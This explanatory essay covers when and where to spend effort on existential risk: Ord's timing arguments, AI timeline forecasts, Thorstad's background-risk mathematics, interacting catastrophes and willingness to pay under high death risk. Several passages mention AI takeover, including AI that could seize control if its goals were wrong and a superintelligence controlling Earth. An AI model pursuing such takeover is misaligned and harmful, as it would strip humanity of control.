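- *Self-improvement* is any lasting gain in ability, such as a degree, better management or political influence. Someone who acquires it early has more years to use it.
- *Growth* means using work now to obtain more work later. Ord thought that an early hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred further hours, though growth slows once a movement has attracted the people who are easiest to persuade.
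- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that people have to complete in order. Builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth storey before they have built the ninth, however many of them there are.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He also accepted some reasons to do specialist research early, such as learning whether a risk was credible or making the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. But the median expert in a recent survey had put an even chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040. With that much time left, he recommended putting more effort into growth, self-improvement and course setting over the next decade, and more into research on specific risks after that.

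Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the speed of scientific progress. The 2014 survey used a different definition, but its date was close to Ord's. The time left has since fallen from 26 years to 12. On his earlier reasoning, a larger share of effort should now go into direct work.

A three-year deadline would strengthen that conclusion, because a movement needs time to grow. The effective altruism community, for which Ord was writing, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when work on AI does the most good. At 25% a year, a movement is 28 times as large after 15 years but only about twice as large after three. Nearsightedness also matters less, since people can see a danger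 three years away more clearly than one 25 years away.

### Why each person may count for more

If little time is left, fewer people will work on the problem before the deadline, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total work. In the earlier example, a catastrophe threatens a million lives and could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years of work to prevent. A field of 1,000 people will put in 3,000 person-years before a three-year deadline. If the deadline is 15 years away, the field has time to grow and might average 3,000 people, for a total of 45,000 person-years. When nobody knows how hard the problem is, the value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the total work done before the deadline.

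| | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort, in person-years | 3,000 | 45,000 |
| Chance of success | 37% | 66% |
| Lives saved by one extra person-year | 36 | 2.4 |
| Lives saved by one extra person who works until the deadline | 109 | 36 |

An extra person-year is worth 15 times as much before the near deadline, even though the outlook is worse. But someone who works until the deadline contributes three years if it is near and 15 if it is far, so their total contribution is worth only three times as much in the near case.

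The need for training shrinks the advantage further. Someone who needs two years of training can work for one year before the near deadline, saving 36 lives, or for 13 years before the later one, saving 31. A near deadline therefore gives the most leverage to people who already have the necessary skills.

The advantage disappears if the necessary steps take longer than three years. Suppose nobody can prevent the catastrophe without a safety test that runs for four years. Then an extra person-year before a three-year deadline is worth nothing, however few people are working on the problem. If you don't know whether the steps will fit, you can multiply the value by the chance that they do. An extra person-year is worth more before the three-year deadline than before the 15-year one if the chance of finishing in three years is above 1 in 15, or about 7%, assuming the steps are sure to fit into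 15 years.

Forethought also concludes that how much to focus on early dates depends on who is acting. Its note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately concentrate on early dates. It recommends that funders focus closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully without time to start projects and train people.

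Two of the note's authors also estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Both rated it 30–50% better with a 2035 date than with a 2027 one, largely because they thought a sudden early transition was more likely to leave a few people in control. To prefer working on the 2027 case, someone would therefore have to expect to reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in that case than in the 2035 one. The authors find it plausible that experienced people can do this. They call the note rough and admit that on a different day they could easily have rated the 2027 future higher.

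### How near the AI deadline is

The most alarming recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

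Less than three months earlier, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The forecast changed mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has in the past.

Other forecasters give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined this as commercially available AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters,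 who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, gave a median of 2047.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI system might be able to seize power before it can do every office job affordably, and the last chance to stop it could come years before most of a panel reaches agreement. But part of the gap is real disagreement, and the recent record is evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it less. The panel's own short-term forecasts also look too slow. Its median expert expected that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported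 a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes.

This doesn't show that the early dates are right, because people can underestimate 18 months of progress on software tasks and still be correct that a complete replacement for professionals is decades away. Forecasts also change quickly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* (2026), forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Anyone who had planned a career around the prevailing date would have had to revise the plan twice in three years.

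### Spreading effort or betting on an early date

Ord concludes in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around a single date. His own 80% range for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred, and he gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. He thinks a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, so one started now has about a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late and keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord was at first unsure whether to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AI might be too close. He has since met many people who say it inspired them to work on the largest risks.

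The 80% figure leaves out the extra value of working when few others do, which Ord acknowledges is sometimes the larger effect. The example with two deadlines shows how much this can matter. If there is a 20% chance that the deadline is three years away and an 80% chance that it is 15 years away, a person-year of direct work now saves about nine lives on average. Nearly four fifths of that value comes from the 20% chance that the deadline is near.

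A slow project that achieves nothing in the first three years can still be the better choice, but each person-year spent on it now must eventually do as much good as nearly five person-years of direct work. That figure would be 16 if the near deadline had a 50% chance, and less than two if it had a 5% chance. The choice between fast and slow work therefore depends heavily on whose forecast you believe. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they allow for uncertain dates, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

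A post on the blog Multiplier accepts Ord's point about uncertain dates but argues for giving the early ones much more weight. Its example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective through 2036 and make no difference after that. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equals seven years of ordinary work.

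The post then uses estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to discuss when people will make the most important decisions about AI. It also discusses how much influence one person will have at that time.

| | Share of important decisions | Influence of one person | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 2029–2036 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| After 2036 | 40 | ⅓ | 13 |

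The period after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference by then. Going by the shares alone, the degree scores 45 × 1.4 = 63 and skipping it scores 15 + 45 = 60, so the degree is slightly better. With the weights, skipping it scores 90 and the degree still scores 63.

The weights come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey, and the post's author says they may be totally wrong. But skipping the degree is better whenever work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as later work, so the weight doesn't need to be as high as three. The conclusion is more sensitive to the benefit of the degree, because a degree that doubled the person's effectiveness would make up for even the threefold weight.

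Greenblatt's estimates also suggest that decisions made after powerful AI arrives will still matter. He expects 40% of the important decisions to come after 2036, although he thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. If people survive the first dangerous years, they will still have to decide how to use the technology.

Another argument for concentrating on early dates is that preparation for a near danger has to happen now, while work for a later one can start once the early dates have passed. This is true of research that any competent team could begin in 2032, but not of work that grows over time or has to go through many stages. In 2009 Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined. People who start such an organisation five years late can't make up the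 lost years by hiring more staff.

In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin, 2026), Ord agreed that work aimed at early dates has special advantages because it is more concrete, fewer people do it, and it prepares for the time when society is least ready. But he rejected advising everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He preferred that people specialise, so that together they cover the range of dates. For example, a scientist in an AI company can prepare for next year while somebody else founds a research field.

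What each person should do about a near deadline depends on what others are already doing. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord suspects that AI safety professionals already hedge heavily against an early date, and may even be betting on one, while governments and academics prepare too little for it. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of how people divide their effort. If he is right, concentrating on the next three years would be good advice for a government ministry but bad advice for the AI safety field, which is already doing so.

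Betting on an early date can also damage a cause if the date passes and nothing happens. Ord expects this to lead some people to dismiss warnings about AI when 2027 comes, because the press treated a scenario set in that year as a firm prediction. He also worries that people who expect everything to be over soon will give up their principles to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments, though different people may be in charge if AI arrives in 2035.

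### Work that fits before a near deadline

A near deadline favours people who can start now with existing methods. Forethought's examples include detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use. If the deadline is 2027, outreach to school and university students looks much less valuable, and so does supporting candidates for junior political office, who would need years to reach more powerful positions. Building a strong AI safety community in China would probably also take too long. Ord's list of slow work includes doctorates, new organisations and foundational research.

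Some research may be worth starting even if people can't finish it before the deadline. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished projects to capable future AI researchers. Even a very incomplete research programme would then help people direct the AI systems' work instead of leaving the choice of what to work on to the systems. This requires a period when AI is good enough to finish the research and people can still trust and direct it. If that period is very short or never comes, the unfinished work is wasted. The argument also doesn't apply to most other dangers, such as floods, because they don't bring a new way to finish the preparations.

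A good idea can take years to think of, even if it is quick to carry out. Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was giving up its nuclear bombers. Someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where spy planes could see them. Ord complains that people now declare an agreement on AI impossible to verify after thinking about the problem for less than a day. They may be right, but if a solution would take years to think of, a near deadline is a reason to start looking immediately.

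Postponing the deadline can be more valuable than any work done before it. In the earlier example, postponing a three-year deadline by one year lets the same 1,000 people put in another 1,000 person-years, which raises the chance of success by three percentage points. Adding a third more people from the start would do the same. But if success requires a four-year test, extra people don't help, while the extra year raises the chance of success from zero to 40%, provided the test starts now.

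That is the reasoning behind calls for a pause in AI development. Lifland and colleagues say that if superhuman AI researchers are coming in 2027, a pause or substantial slowdown is incredibly urgent, because companies are not on track to make such systems pursue the right goals. They would like the whole industry to pause first and an international agreement to follow. But hurried measures can do harm, and the steps in a pause must be taken in order. Constantin reports Christiano's worry that if companies slowed down for safety while their security was still weak, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Companies would therefore have to finish months of security work before they could rely on a slowdown to gain any time.

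## Whether averting one danger is worth less when others remain

Averting a catastrophe saves only what other dangers don't later destroy. If a sea wall saves a town from a flood but an earthquake levels the town the following year, the wall has given its people one more year. The size of the loss averted therefore depends on background risk, meaning the risk from other dangers. People who think the world is very dangerous usually expect background risk to be high, and high background risk can make averting any single catastrophe less valuable.

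### Thorstad's argument that pessimism weakens the case

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, calls ignoring background risk a mistake. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he considers people who believe both that humanity has a high chance of extinction this century, say 20%, and that reducing this risk is astronomically more important than work on problems like poverty. He argues that the first belief undermines the second.

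He begins with Ord's model, in which every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r*. People have a (1 − *r*) chance of surviving one century, a (1 − *r*)² chance of surviving two, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

This is worth four centuries at a risk of 20% and 999 centuries at 0.1%. Ord's figure of *v*/*r* is one century higher because he counts the present century whether or not people survive it.

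Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, which includes the century itself and the same expected future that people had at its start. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it gains *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv* at any level of risk, as Ord found. An action that lowers the risk by an absolute amount *f* gains *f* × *v*/*r*, which falls as the risk rises. The table gives the values in centuries.

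| | Risk of 2% per century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving this century | 50 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gain from removing one percentage point | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.011 |

For a single catastrophe, reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth the same at any baseline risk. Here the value depends on the baseline, because *r* is the risk in every later century as well as this one. If the risk were 90% this century and 2% in each century after it, removing a point from this century's risk would again be worth half a century. So the value of the work falls because of pessimism about the later centuries.

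Thorstad claims only that optimists have more to save by preventing disasters, though the headline of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) could be read to mean that they are better at preventing them.

In this model, reducing this century's risk can gain at most one century's worth of value. Removing a trillionth of the risk would gain a trillionth of a century, which is about ten months of one person's life if eight billion people are alive throughout. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. But a century's value is still large enough that removing a hundredth of the risk would gain eight billion years of life.

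Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk may be quite valuable, and that some of it may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today. His argument hardly affects the value of the work to them. Cutting a 20% chance of extinction to 19.8% would save, in expectation, 16 million of the eight billion people now living, even if no generations followed them.

### Centuries that grow in value

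Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may live in them and live better. Thorstad therefore lets the value of the *N*th century grow in proportion to *N*, *N*² or *N*³. Cubic growth might suit a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as this one.

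| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows with *N* | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with *N*² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Grows with *N*³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth makes reducing risk more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds far more value when the risk is low, because people have to survive for a long time to benefit from it. Sixty centuries is a substantial gain, but Thorstad doubts that cubic growth would continue indefinitely, and the gain is smaller if the growth starts late.

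Reducing the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If every century has the same value and carries a 20% risk, cutting that risk by a tenth in all of them would be worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths would be worth 45 centuries. Eliminating all risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

### If the danger is temporary

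Most pessimists don't expect the risk to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and either learns to control that power or perishes. Thorstad thinks the idea of such a period is the best way to defend both beliefs at once.

His earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), gives the formula. Suppose that *N* centuries, including this one, each carry a risk *r*, and that anyone who survives them reaches a safe future worth *V*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk then gains

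*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *fV*

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it can't exceed *fv*. The second term matters much more than the first if the safe future is long. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*, but people must then survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries to reach safety.

A higher risk increases the second term in one way and reduces it in another. There is more risk to remove now, but people are less likely to survive the rest of the dangerous period. Differentiating *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) with respect to *r* gives

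(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 2) × (1 − *Nr*)

This is positive when *r* is below 1/*N* and negative when it is above, so the work becomes more valuable as the risk rises to 1/*N* and less valuable beyond that. The value peaks at a risk of 50% with two dangerous centuries and 10% with ten. With only one, it keeps rising until the risk reaches 100%.

Suppose the safe future is worth 10,000 centuries. The table shows how many centuries the second term adds if people remove a tenth of this century's risk.

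| Dangerous centuries | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 20% | Risk of 50% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 160 | 250 | 90 |
| 5 | 10 | 66 | 82 | 31 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 39 | 27 | 1 | almost 0 |

If this century is the only dangerous one, the work is nine times as valuable when the risk is 90% as when it is 10%, which is what people who argue from urgency would expect. But the same work is almost worthless if a 90% risk per century continues for ten centuries.

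Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life will probably follow, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. However, other fatal risks can affect what people spend on their own safety in more than one way.

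The condition *r* = 1/*N* assumes that effort removes a share of the risk. Suppose effort removes one percentage point instead. If only one century is dangerous, that point is worth 100 centuries at any level of risk. If two or more are dangerous, it is worth less when the risk is higher. So even someone who is sure that the danger is temporary needs to know how effort changes the risk.

A long dangerous period also favours work with lasting effects. If each of five dangerous centuries carries a 50% risk, removing a tenth of the risk gains 31 centuries when the reduction applies only to this century, and 191 when it applies to all five. Making the world safe one century sooner would double the chance of getting through the dangerous period, from about 3% to 6%, and gain more than 300 centuries.

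### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall soon enough or far enough. Pessimists think it is high because people have invented technologies that could destroy humanity. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. Any safer period that followed would also have to be extremely safe. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a critic's reply, restates this point with an example in which a risk of only 0.001% per thousand years leaves humanity less than a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years.

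Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting safety. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. He complains that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. He takes international unity as a test case. If the government of a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone, it would be acting for twenty times as many people. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He thinks unity would help, but by orders of magnitude too little, since a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is two-thousandfold.

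The second reason is an economic model Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under suitable assumptions, risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but he objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of risk, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

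Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth. Colonies many light years apart might have years of warning, but establishing them would take many millennia.

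These objections leave out the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the other risks, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post that criticises his work, relies partly on this idea. It also uses Cotton-Barratt's distinction between *state risks*, which continue for as long as people remain in a certain situation, and *transition risks*, which people face once. Nuclear war is a state risk because it could happen in any year while the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk. The post's author admits that some danger might persist unless one benign system gained a permanent advantage over its competitors.

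On this view, a near and very high risk of AI takeover looks more like a single dangerous century than a long series of them. But that supports the argument from urgency only if people who survive the arrival of AI are then fairly safe from other dangers.

Lasting safety doesn't have to be certain to affect the value of reducing risk now. The post's author subjectively puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. Suppose the chance is 10%, and that surviving this century would then bring a safe future worth 10,000 centuries. Otherwise, the risk stays at 20% per century for ever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 200 centuries in the first case and 0.1 in the second, or about 20 on average. The constant-risk case would contribute more than half of the value only if the chance of lasting safety were below 1 in 2,000.

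Doubt about the level of a constant risk has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which leaves less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the 0.1% figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving for 10,000 years at about 18%, almost all of it because the lower figure might be right. Thorstad's formulas are correct for a known risk, but using a single best guess in them can greatly understate the value of the work, as it can with problems of unknown difficulty.

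### Several dangers at once

Suppose two independent catastrophes could each kill everyone, one with a risk of 90% and the other with a risk of 50%. The chance of surviving both is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Cutting the larger risk from 90% to 80% raises the chance of survival to 20% × 50%, or 10%. Eliminating the smaller risk also raises it to 10%, so reducing the larger risk by 10 percentage points does as much good as reducing the smaller one by 50.

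The 50% risk halves the value of work on the larger one. Cutting the larger risk by ten points adds five points to the chance of survival, but would add ten if the 50% risk didn't exist. Work on the smaller risk loses even more of its value, because people who escape that catastrophe will probably die in the other.

Ord works through such cases in an appendix to *The Precipice*. With independent risks of 90% and 10%, eliminating the larger is 81 times as important as eliminating the smaller. The larger risk is nine times as likely to happen, and eliminating it leaves a 90% chance of surviving the other risk, compared with 10% if the smaller is eliminated instead. He also considers four independent risks of 50%. Together they leave a survival chance of about 6%, and eliminating them one after another raises it to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%. As with the seven missiles, eliminating the first risk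 seems to achieve little. These effects nearly disappear when the risks are small. With risks of 10% and 1%, reducing the larger by one percentage point is worth only a tenth more than reducing the smaller by the same amount.

When people divide money between dangers, they often miss how much a small improvement against the deadliest one can raise their overall chance of survival. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked 2,072 participants to split a fixed budget between several independent existential risks. In one of their examples, the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%. Participants responded sensibly to how much difference money made to each risk, but gave too little to the risks they were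 least likely to survive, even when the researchers emphasised the chances of survival. In real life, uncertainty about whether money will reduce such a risk may be a better reason to give it little.

A high risk can be the better one to work on even when it is hard to reduce. The table compares a 99% risk with a 10% risk. It shows the expected number of lives saved by one unit of effort, assuming that unit adds 0.1 to the log odds of surviving either risk.

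| | Effort on the 99% risk | Effort on the 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each danger threatens a different million people | 1,040 | 8,650 |
| Both dangers threaten the same million people | 940 | 86 |

When the dangers threaten different people, effort on the 10% risk saves about eight times as many lives as effort on the 99% risk. When the same people have to survive both, effort on the 99% risk saves about eleven times as many. Someone who recommends leaving a nearly hopeless danger for a more manageable one should check whether the people saved from the manageable danger would die from the other. If the alternative is to prevent earlier deaths, such as from malaria, the second comparison doesn't fully apply, because those people would gain some years of life even if the catastrophe later killed them.

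Dangers may not be independent, either. If the 50% catastrophe could happen only in cases where the 90% one would happen too, people would have a 10% chance of survival, and eliminating the smaller risk would not improve that chance.

Ord suggests that the world divide its resources in proportion to how much each danger contributes to the total risk, provided the dangers are equally tractable. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he pays too little attention to differences in tractability. The tractability of an almost uncontrollable risk is in dispute, so Ord's rule can't settle how many resources such a risk should get.

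### Catastrophes that leave survivors

When a catastrophe would leave survivors, as most would, the presence of other dangers can make averting it more valuable. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show this with two disasters that are certain to happen unless people pay to avert them. Each would halve future consumption, so both would cut it to a quarter. Welfare is −1 ÷ consumption, summed over today and the future, so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor.

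Averting one disaster is worth more when another remains, as long as *risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, is greater than 1. Economists usually put it between 2 and 5. Consider an example in which risk aversion is 2 and each disaster would halve future consumption. If only one disaster threatens, averting it raises future consumption from a half to one and future welfare from −2 to −1. If a second disaster is going to happen anyway, averting the first raises consumption from a quarter to a half and welfare from −4 to −2, which is twice the gain. People would give up 33% of their consumption, now and later, to avert the disaster in the first case and 40% in the second.

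As a result, two projects can each be worthwhile alone but not together. Suppose averting either disaster takes 35% of consumption.

| | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project passes the usual test, since people would pay 40% for it and it costs 35%. But once they have averted one disaster, averting the other is worth just 33%, so the best choice is to avert exactly one.

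Choosing the best project first and then adding others can also miss the best combination. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, one of three projects is the best to do alone, but the best combination is the other two.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), the two economists extended the model to disasters that kill people and again found that each danger makes people willing to pay more to avert the other. But at a risk aversion of 2, the model treats a death as if the person had lived on and lost roughly 88% of their wealth, so a later recession still counts as making that person poorer. This may work for a pandemic that kills one person in twenty, but it makes little sense for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

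Martin and Pindyck applied the method to seven real dangers: a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They used rough estimates and stress that many of the numbers are speculative. Considered alone, averting each danger is worth more than it costs. With a risk aversion of 2, however, society should avert only five of them, leaving out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With a risk aversion of 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

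Their rule explains the first result. Once society has decided on the other five projects, a further one has to add about 1.45 times as much welfare as it takes away to be worth doing. The climate project adds about 1.2 times as much and the earthquake project about 1.1, so neither qualifies. A project that added ten times as much would easily qualify. Other dangers are therefore a reason to drop projects that add only slightly more welfare than they take away, but not those that add many times more.

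## What people will pay to reduce a high risk of their own death

People often pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, for example by buying a safer car. Economists have asked whether people would pay more or less for the same reduction if they would probably die anyway. The answer depends on how much people value the money they would leave behind, which also matters for a catastrophe that could kill everyone.

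In a puzzle devised by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, you are forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, but you can pay to remove one bullet first. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, although either removal lowers the risk of death by one in six. Psychologists call this the *certainty effect*, the tendency to value a reduction in risk more when it brings the risk down to zero.

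Expected utility theory implies the opposite if you have no heirs and money is worthless to you after death. Suppose paying the highest price you would accept lowers the value of being alive by a share *x*. At that price, paying and not paying are equally good.

- With one bullet, 5/6 = 1 × (1 − *x*), so *x* is a sixth.
- With four bullets, 2/6 = 3/6 × (1 − *x*), so *x* is a third.

You should therefore pay twice as much when there are four bullets. Removing one raises your chance of survival by half, from two in six to three in six. You also have an even chance of dying after you pay, and the money would then be of no use to you.

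In *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a post on the blog The Big Questions, the economist Steven Landsburg considers a variation that compares paying to remove both of two bullets with paying to remove one of four. Almost everyone would pay more to remove both, but Landsburg argues that the two offers are worth the same.

1. Removing both bullets from a six-chambered gun eliminates a one in three chance of death. Removing the only bullet from a three-chambered gun does the same.
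2. Suppose there is an even chance that your captors will shoot you before you can play with the three-chambered gun. If they do, it won't matter what you paid. If they don't, you are in the same position as before, so you should offer the same price.
3. If the six-chambered gun holds four bullets and only one is for sale, there is an even chance that one of the other three kills you. Otherwise, one of the three remaining chambers holds a bullet, which is the situation in step 2.

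Several readers objected that the first offer lowers the risk by 33 percentage points and the second by only 17, so the first must be worth twice as much. Landsburg replied that the second also costs half as much on average, because you have only an even chance of needing the money. He admits he got the puzzle wrong at first.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Zeckhauser's roulette* takes the argument to an extreme by imagining a gun with a trillion chambers. Two are empty, one holds a bullet that you can pay to remove, and the rest hold bullets that you can't. Death is almost certain, but you should still pay up to a third of the value of being alive. You shouldn't pay everything you have, because you might land on one of the two chambers that were already empty and live in poverty for nothing.

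Other contributors rejected the assumptions. Some care about their heirs, and some would hate to enrich a kidnapper. One would feel like a cheapskate if he died when he could have bought complete safety, but like a victim if he died when paying would still have left three bullets. People with such concerns can reasonably pay more for complete safety. The theory's answer applies only to someone who doesn't care what happens to the money after death.

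### The dead-anyway effect

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) worked out the general case in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. Here *p* is your risk of death, *A* is the value of being alive with your present wealth, and *D* is the value of being dead and leaving that wealth behind. *A*′ and *D*′ are the values of an extra dollar if you live and if you die.

Lowering the risk by a small amount *r* gains *r* × (*A* − *D*). Paying *m* dollars for it loses *m* × [(1 − *p*)*A*′ + *pD*′], because you will miss the money at one rate if you live and at another if you die. The most you should pay makes the two equal:

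*m* ÷ *r* = (*A* − *D*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*A*′ + *pD*′]

The top of this fraction is the difference in value between life and death, and the bottom is the average value of a dollar. If a dollar is worth less to you after death than while you are alive, a higher risk of death lowers that average, so you should be willing to pay more for each unit of risk removed. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the *dead-anyway effect*.

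The table shows how many times as much you should pay for a small reduction in risk as someone whose risk is close to zero.

| Value of a dollar after death, compared with its value in life | Risk of 50% | Risk of 90% | Risk of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| A tenth | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| Half | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as much | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If money is worthless after death, someone who would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death when otherwise safe should pay $500 for the same reduction when their risk of death is 90%. But if money keeps at least a tenth of its value after death, they should never pay more than ten times the original $50, however high the risk.

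The formula applies only to small payments. Paying for a large reduction in risk can leave the buyer poor, which makes each further dollar harder to give up. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the *high-payment effect*. A town near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of a death on average, but few people facing a 10% risk alone would pay $1 million to remove it. In one of their examples, 100 people face an average of one death between them. They would pay more in total to remove a tenth of the risk when it all falls on one person, but more to remove a quarter of it when everyone shares it equally.

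Pratt and Zeckhauser don't think governments should pay more to protect people at high risk just because those people would pay more themselves. A dying patient will probably never need the money she spends, but most of the taxpayers' money a government spends would otherwise have been useful to someone. If equally rich people had to choose a policy before learning which of them would be at high risk, they would want each public dollar to remove as much risk as possible, no matter whose.

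Porat and Tabbach (2010), in *Risk of Death*, describe a patient with no family, $4 million and a 40% chance of survival. An operation would raise that chance to 50%. He values being alive at $1 million, plus a dollar for every dollar he has left to spend. Without the operation, his prospects are worth 40% × $5 million, or $2 million. If he pays $1 million for the operation, they are worth 50% × $4 million, which is also $2 million. He would therefore pay up to $1 million.

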